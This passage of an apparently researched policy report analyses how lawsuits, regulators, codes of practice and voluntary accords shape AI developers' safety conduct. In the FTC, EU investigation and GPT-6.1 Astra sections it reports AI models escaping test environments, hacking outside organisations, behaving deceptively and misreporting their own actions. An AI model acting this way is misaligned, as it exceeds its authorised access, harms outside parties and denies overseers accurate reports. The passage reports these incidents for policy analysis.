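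Other rulings in 2026 went partly for Workday and partly against it. Claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). But Workday did not have to hand over its own bias-testing data because the judge found it protected by attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's case listing, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A company that tests its hiring tools for bias through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep bad results from the people the tools rejected.

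More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

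Workday says that employers switch on and configure the features and make the decisions themselves, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence for either side, because most job applications fail. To measure a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare success rates by age, and Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages.

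Regulators usually demand more than courts do, but that has partly reversed. In 2023 the EEOC was warning companies about disparate impact from hiring software. Now federal agencies are retreating while a court hears such a claim against Workday. Judge Lin has neither found that Workday discriminated nor required it to add any safeguard. She has decided only that the law may apply to a company like Workday, but that still gives other vendors a reason to check their tools.

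### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State officials have obtained safeguards under laws even further removed from AI. OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. To restructure that business in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to block the plan. Both must make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, and can sue charities that do not. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so the attorneys general could treat safety as a question of charity law.

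They also had good timing. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, and even a lawsuit that the states went on to lose could have taken longer than that. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main safety conditions were these:

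- On safety and security questions, the directors of the new company may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes or stop the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
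- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

No American court had required a developer to give a committee the power to stop a release, and a court probably would not have done so under charity law. OpenAI accepted these stricter conditions so that its restructuring could go ahead.

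Neither attorney general appears to have taken public action to enforce OpenAI's commitments by early December 2026. Checking whether the committee exists and who sits on it would be fairly easy, but proving that a director thought about profit when voting on a safety question would be much harder unless someone wrote it down. The attorneys general could sue if OpenAI broke its commitments, but an ordinary ChatGPT user probably could not.

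### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC began using its existing powers over misleading claims to examine the safety of frontier AI. It had opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

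The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might build a deception case. No federal statute requires a developer to follow its own safety policy. But if a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release, and it doesn't, the FTC can argue that it misled its customers. A voluntary promise can thus become enforceable without a new law, and so might promises made under the White House accord of September 2026. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to consumers, which is harder for a technical policy that few customers have read than for an advertising slogan.

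This approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the FTC has more statements to check when a developer publishes detailed safety commitments than when it publishes nothing.

An unfairness case would not depend on promises but would face other obstacles. The court in *LabMD* held that an unfair practice must also violate a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. The FTC's reasoning on Rytr would make it harder to blame a developer for what its customers do with a model. That reasoning would be less of an obstacle if the model did the hacking during the developer's own tests.

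On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day. It has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

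The states are using similar laws. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case is further along than the FTC's investigation, which has not yet led to a public complaint. If Anthropic or OpenAI settles with the FTC, the consent order could contain safety requirements that no court has considered, and later commissioners could cancel it as quickly as the current ones cancelled Rytr's.

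## Codes of practice and technical standards

Codes of practice and technical standards are meant for a whole industry, whereas a consent order binds one company and later commissioners can cancel it. Each company chooses whether to follow a code or standard, but lawmakers, regulators and judges can attach consequences to that choice, so it can affect whether the company has broken the law.

### Three ways a voluntary standard gains legal effect

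EU product law gives products made to a "harmonised standard" a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that they meet the legal requirement the standard covers unless the regulators can prove otherwise. Committees at the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards at the European Commission's request, for example to cover the requirement that an AI system be accurate. A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the requirement. In a 2016 dispute over Irish building stone, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so it can interpret them.

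A statutory safe harbour can go further and protect a company that has broken the law or caused harm. The legislature names a standard and offers a defence or a lower penalty to companies that follow it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence against some claims if it can prove that its security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework.

A standard can also matter without a statute. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. The classic case on the limits of that evidence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, and other tugs had sheltered in time, but these two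 tugs had no working receivers.

Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable because a reliable set cost little. He wrote that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology, and courts must in the end decide what is required.

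If an AI agent escaped from a test and destroyed a hospital's records, the developer could show that it had tested the agent as carefully as its competitors test theirs. The hospital could reply, citing Hand, that the whole industry tests too little. The hospital would have an easier case if most developers had signed a code requiring outside testing and this developer had skipped that testing. A voluntary code could thus raise the legal minimum even for companies that never signed it, though no court appears to have used an AI code in this way.

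### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework's four functions, a company decides who is responsible for AI risks (govern), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm (map), tests it (measure), and deals with the most serious risks first (manage). In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers twelve risks, including false answers and help with weapons.

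The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Each company decides how much risk it will accept, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, describes a management system for AI that includes written policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and regular internal reviews. Unlike the NIST framework, it offers certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether a company has the system and uses it. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The auditor reviews a company's procedures and does not test whether a particular model is safe.

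Several American states reward companies for following such frameworks, but the rewards are narrower than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests.

| Law | Standard | Reward | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, data protection (2018) | NIST's cybersecurity framework and similar ones | Defence to some claims over data breaches | Since November 2018 |
| Tennessee, privacy (2023) | NIST's privacy framework | Defence to alleged breaches of the privacy law | Since July 2025 |
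| Texas, AI (2025) | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | No liability if the company's own internal review finds the violation | Since January 2026 |
| Colorado, AI (2024) | NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Defence if the company also found and fixed the violation | Never; lawmakers replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect |

The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, so NIST can change what earns the law's reward without a vote by the Texas legislature. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

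### The delayed European standards

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish by the end of 2026. None of the standards appears to have taken legal effect by early December 2026, so companies cannot yet rely on them for a presumption of conformity. Lawmakers have meanwhile postponed the high-risk rules.

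A company cannot use ISO/IEC 42001 instead, because that standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is about the harm a product may do to people's health, safety and rights.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standard either. Until one exists, Article 55 of the Act lets developers of the most powerful models rely on a code of practice (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

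### What the EU code adds to the AI Act

The Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the full text.

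Article 55 sets out the duties of these developers in four short points. The code turns them into ten commitments with detailed measures.

| Article 55 of the Act | What signatories of the code promise |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Let qualified independent evaluators test it too, unless it is as safe as a model already assessed or a proper search finds no evaluator |
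| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Always assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Set measurable risk tiers in advance and proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Report within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, 5 days after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm |
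| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Protect the model against insiders, and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months |
| No equivalent | Give the AI Office a safety report on each new model, and promote a "healthy risk culture" among staff |

The code's clearest addition to the Act is outside testing. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*) mentions testing before release "as appropriate", by the developer or by independent outsiders. A developer that tested thoroughly in-house could therefore argue that it had met the Act, even if it fell short of the code.

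On other points, the code is less strict than it looks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice, but noted that companies decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. It was reassured that companies must set the tiers in advance, which should prevent them from relaxing the tiers just before a release. However, signatories may update their frameworks if they record and explain the change. They also need only publish summaries of their safety documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

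Under Article 55, only harmonised standards bring a "presumption of conformity", so CSET was not quite right when it also described this as the benefit of signing the code. A company may rely on the code to show compliance, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence that the company complies. The AI Office could accept that a signatory had carried out every measure and still find a breach of the Act.

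### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An undated list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic but no leading Chinese developer. The number of signatories is a weak indicator of frontier safety, because many are smaller companies whose models are unlikely to fall under the safety chapter.

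xAI signed only that chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright provisions as overreach, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

Meta did not sign the EU code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

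The European Commission treats the code of practice as optional, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's guidance on signing, these companies must demonstrate compliance in another way and report their measures to the AI Office. They are expected to explain why the measures are sufficient, for example with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about them. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), the Commission's guidelines make following the code a factor in setting fines.

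This reply does not address whether Kaplan was right. He had a reasonable point about outside testing, though a court could read the duty to mitigate systemic risks broadly enough to include much of the code. Refusing to sign also gained Meta less freedom than it might seem, because the AI Office could still measure Meta's alternative against the code. But the Commission can fine Meta only for breaching the Act, and Meta could ask the EU courts whether the Act requires a measure it left out.

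### What signing has changed since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules of procedure that let the European Commission's evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

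For most signatories the change has been gradual. The AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes these talks as the Commission's first choice. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some companies had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

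That fits the promise of lighter treatment for companies that cooperate, but it is weak evidence that signing made the difference, because the Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the whole code and voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and still sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission has not yet announced a fine under these powers, so nobody knows how much signing would reduce one.

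### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The requests followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

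Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for such work. If the escaped models were still unreleased, the companies can argue that Article 55 did not yet apply.

The Commission has several possible answers:

- Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use. If nothing before release counted, that word would mean little, although it could refer to work on a model that is already on sale.
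- The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Hacking a live website certainly happens in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as trying a system out for its intended purpose, which describes an accidental escape poorly.
- In its 2025 guidelines the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run. On that view, the duties reach back to the tests once the company releases the model. The guidelines do not bind a court.
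- The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company's own use of a model can count as placing it on the market, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This helps only if the company had built the model into a system that was in use.

People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case would be much easier if the models were versions of ones already on sale in Europe. OpenAI may also be able to argue that it disclosed its incident in July, before the power to fine took effect.

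The code is less ambiguous than the Act. Its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. Either company could therefore have broken its promises without breaking the Act, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act. If a court accepted the research exemption, the code's rules on testing before release would be demands that companies had accepted but the law did not impose.

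### The White House accord and the Paris Call

American developers face no federal equivalent of Article 55, and the White House has relied on voluntary terms. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government checks of advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). The companies and the government agreed on a framework in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text.

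On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which would determine what the auditors check, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

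The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is vaguer still. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate".

| | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others; xAI in part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others |
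| Notable absence | Meta | None of the largest American developers | Google, Meta |
| Outside checks | Independent tests of the riskiest models | Auditors | Tests "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | Before release, and 2 to 15 days for incidents | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| If a company breaks its promise | The Commission can act if the company also broke the Act | No penalty of its own; the FTC could act if the promise misled customers | No penalty |

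Meta accepted the American accord after rejecting the European code. The accord calls for less detail than the code and is not backed by a statute, so a company risks less by signing it.

### Antitrust law and shared limits

None of the three texts sets a common limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly companies may develop one. Such a limit would carry a legal risk in the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that agree to delay products restrict what customers can buy, whatever their motive.

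Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids could lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Standards bodies have no general immunity. In 1988 the Court let a maker of plastic electrical conduit keep its verdict against a steel competitor, which had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote the plastic product down. Informal government approval does not protect an agreement either, as the Court held in a 1940 price-fixing case against oil companies.

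On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

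The subscribers face two large obstacles. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives can express the same opinion in public without agreeing on anything. They must also show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult when the companies have kept releasing stronger models. Private messages in which each company promised to wait for the others would strengthen their case.

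The antitrust risk depends on what companies promise. Each can hire an auditor or report incidents without restricting its competitors, so the White House accord and the Paris Call look fairly low-risk. A joint promise to stop training above a certain level would be far riskier, even though it might do more for AI safety. A company is generally free to pause by itself, but it may lose customers to those that continue.

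In November most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which agreements the government would not challenge, but it would not bind a judge in a case brought by private subscribers.

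## Whether frontier AI companies change what they do

A company can sign a code, join an accord or publish a new privacy notice without changing how it builds its models. To tell whether demands beyond the legal minimum have any effect, researchers have to look at what companies did afterwards and whether they would have done it anyway.

### What would count as evidence

A regulator's demand has changed a company's conduct if the company acted after the demand, would not have acted without it, and kept the change once the pressure ended. Dates usually show whether the change came after the demand. It is harder to establish whether the company would have acted anyway, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the demand.

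Regional differences can help show whether a regulator's demand caused a change. If a company adds an opt-out only in Europe, its general attitude to privacy cannot explain the difference, because the same managers run the service elsewhere. If it adds the opt-out everywhere, more people benefit, but a researcher has less reason to credit the European regulator. The changes that are easiest to trace to a demand therefore tend to reach the fewest people.

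A company's decision to keep a safeguard after winning in court can also be misleading, because the statute may require the safeguard anyway or removing it may cost more than keeping it.

### Five demands compared

| Demand | Response | Time taken | Where it applied | After a court loss or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: notices, objection forms and age checks for ChatGPT | OpenAI met seven of nine conditions; the Garante found the rest inadequate | 29 days from the ban | Objection form across Europe, though the order covered only Italy | Court annulled the fine in March 2026; OpenAI does not appear to have removed the notices or forms |
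| Ireland: fix problems with Meta's plan to train on public posts | Meta paused, then resumed with longer notice and a better objection form | About eleven months | Europe | Untested, because there was no order to annul |
| Ireland: stop X training Grok on Europeans' posts | X gave up using about twelve weeks of posts | Days to suspend, about a month to make it permanent | Europe | Untested; the promise is permanent |
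| EU code: outside testing, risk tiers and incident deadlines | Most leading American developers signed, xAI signed one chapter, Meta refused | About three weeks to the first list of signatories | EU market, though developers often sell the same model everywhere | Untested; the code still applies |
| Delaware and California: safety conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI accepted them | Agreed in October 2025, before a year-end funding deadline | The whole company | Untested; neither state has withdrawn them |

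Only the Italian demand has been defeated in court, and it is a poor test of whether companies keep safeguards after a regulator loses. The Rome court annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it, and the GDPR still requires OpenAI to tell people how it uses their data. Removing the notice would have exposed the company to a new case in Ireland.

Meta and X provide the clearest evidence that regulators changed what companies do, because both treated European posts differently from posts elsewhere. The changes were narrow, though, and Meta still trained on the same kind of posts. The attorneys general's conditions go furthest in regulating how a company decides what to release, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever changed a decision.

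### Promises to the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

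In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53.3 per cent on average, ranging from 13.3 per cent for Apple to 83.3 per cent for OpenAI. Every company reported what its models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government.

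A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Some high scores are also generous. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The eight companies that make either averaged 83.9 per cent.

The study also has no measurement from before the promises, so it cannot show that the promises changed anything. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would let them score well without changing. The White House set up no monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

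### Safety and transparency indices

More recent scorecards cover conduct beyond a single pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The experts gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

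The institute relies mostly on public documents, so a careful company that discloses little would score much like a careless one. Its survey filled some gaps, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also cannot check what companies tell it.

The index contains mixed evidence on whether regulation changes what companies do. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, the documents in which each company describes how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks. But the reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and outside testing is where the EU code most clearly goes beyond the AI Act. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers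 had finished testing its model only after its staff had used it widely for some time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall is not due to technical limits. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to prove that a company broke its word. The study rated documents, not behaviour, so a company with a vague framework might still act carefully.

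The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Part of the fall comes from changes to the criteria and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta, which was in both editions, still dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford's researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. If regulators' demands had a strong common effect, the companies' scores should have moved together.

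### Do signatories of the EU code behave differently?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allows a rough comparison before and after the code. It appeared on 17 July 2025, a week after the Commission published the code and two weeks before the first list of signatories.

| Company | EU code | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
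| OpenAI | Signed | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | Refused | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not signed | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

If signing had noticeably improved safety practice, signatories should have gained more than the rest. The three companies that signed the whole code gained 0.15 points on average, while Meta, which refused to sign, gained 0.26. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and its score fell the most. Seven companies are too few to prove that signing has no effect, especially since the institute changed some indicators between the two editions. Meta had to prepare for the AI Act whether it signed or not, which could explain its gain.

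Mistral signed the code and ranked last in 2026, with no published safety framework. This does not prove a breach, because the code does not require signatories to publish their frameworks in full, and its safety chapter may not cover Mistral's models.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared how much developers disclosed about 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories scored slightly higher on average (27.6 against 26.3). They disclosed much more about how to use and deploy a model (63.0 against 46.8 per cent), but less about training data (45.1 against 51.2) and about computing and energy (5.6 against 16.7). *MÖVE*'s explanation is that more of the non-signatories' models have downloadable weights, and a developer that releases weights has to document more.

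The index and the benchmark both predate 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. They describe companies that had signed a code nobody could yet enforce, so later data could differ.

### Systems that organisations abandoned

A safeguard can also be a decision not to release a system, which scorecards of existing products miss. Chappidi and Singh (*To Build or Not to Build?*, 2026) searched a public database of AI incidents and found 91 cases between 2016 and 2025 in which an organisation had dropped an AI system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to about four in ten. Ethical concerns appeared in 81 cases, and feedback from the public, experts or staff in about half. Most cases had several causes.

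Their survey of practitioners gave different results. It collected 17 projects, 12 that organisations had abandoned and 5 that respondents thought they should have abandoned. Legal concerns played a part in only one of the 17. Technical difficulties, cost and internal politics mattered far more.

The contrast probably comes from how the researchers found their cases. The database records public controversies, and 85 per cent of its abandoned systems were already in use, when regulators and journalists could see them. The survey included projects that failed inside organisations without public attention. A regulator is therefore more likely to stop a system already in use than one still in development, at least in this small sample. Neither source deals specifically with frontier AI companies.

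Many systems also came back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, and HireVue removed facial analysis from its hiring software but kept selling the software. Chappidi and Singh excluded such cases from their 91 cases, so their figures leave out the common response of moving a system or changing the part people objected to.

### Statutes, customers and lawsuits

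A change that follows a regulator's demand may have another cause. For safety frameworks, the strongest alternative explanation is legislation. The AI Act has bound the largest developers since August 2025, and Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law, SB-53, requires them to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that wrote fuller frameworks as the laws' deadlines approached may have been trying only to meet the legal minimum.

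Customer demand explains some of the pattern in the scores. Companies disclose most about a model's abilities and proper use, which buyers need to know, and least about training data and computing power, where the information helps competitors and critics more than buyers. A regulator that asks for a notice or a user guide is partly asking for something companies already have a commercial reason to provide.

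The timing suggests that a lawsuit may have done more than regulators to bring about OpenAI's age checks. The Garante demanded age verification in April 2023, but OpenAI relied mainly on users' stated ages for more than two years. It announced a system for estimating users' ages, along with parental controls, in September 2025, a few weeks after it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Legal pressure is growing. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 modelled their case on New Mexico's against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

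### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a product under their own standards. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, after internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

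No regulator appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop the release, and the company gave its own standard as the reason. The decision is therefore the best recent evidence that a company's internal policy can stop a release. It delayed OpenAI by some weeks, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

Other explanations fit the same facts. An OpenAI agent had hacked another company that summer, and the FTC and the European Commission were already examining leading developers. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend to either regulator. Customers would also have disliked a coding agent that misreports its work. Reputation mattered too, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over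 safety concerns* (2026) noted. Companies signed the White House accord the day after the news broke. OpenAI has not published enough about the decision for an outsider to weigh these motives.

### Anthropic relaxes its promise to pause

A company can also easily change a standard it sets for itself. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.

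The argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. The argument against it is that every company can reason this way, so nobody stops first. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises.

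No regulator had demanded Anthropic's promise to pause AI development, so none had a demand to enforce when Anthropic withdrew the promise. The EU code would not have prevented the change either, since it lets signatories revise their frameworks. The Garante's conditions and X's undertaking were much narrower than that promise, but OpenAI and X could not cancel them on their own.

### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

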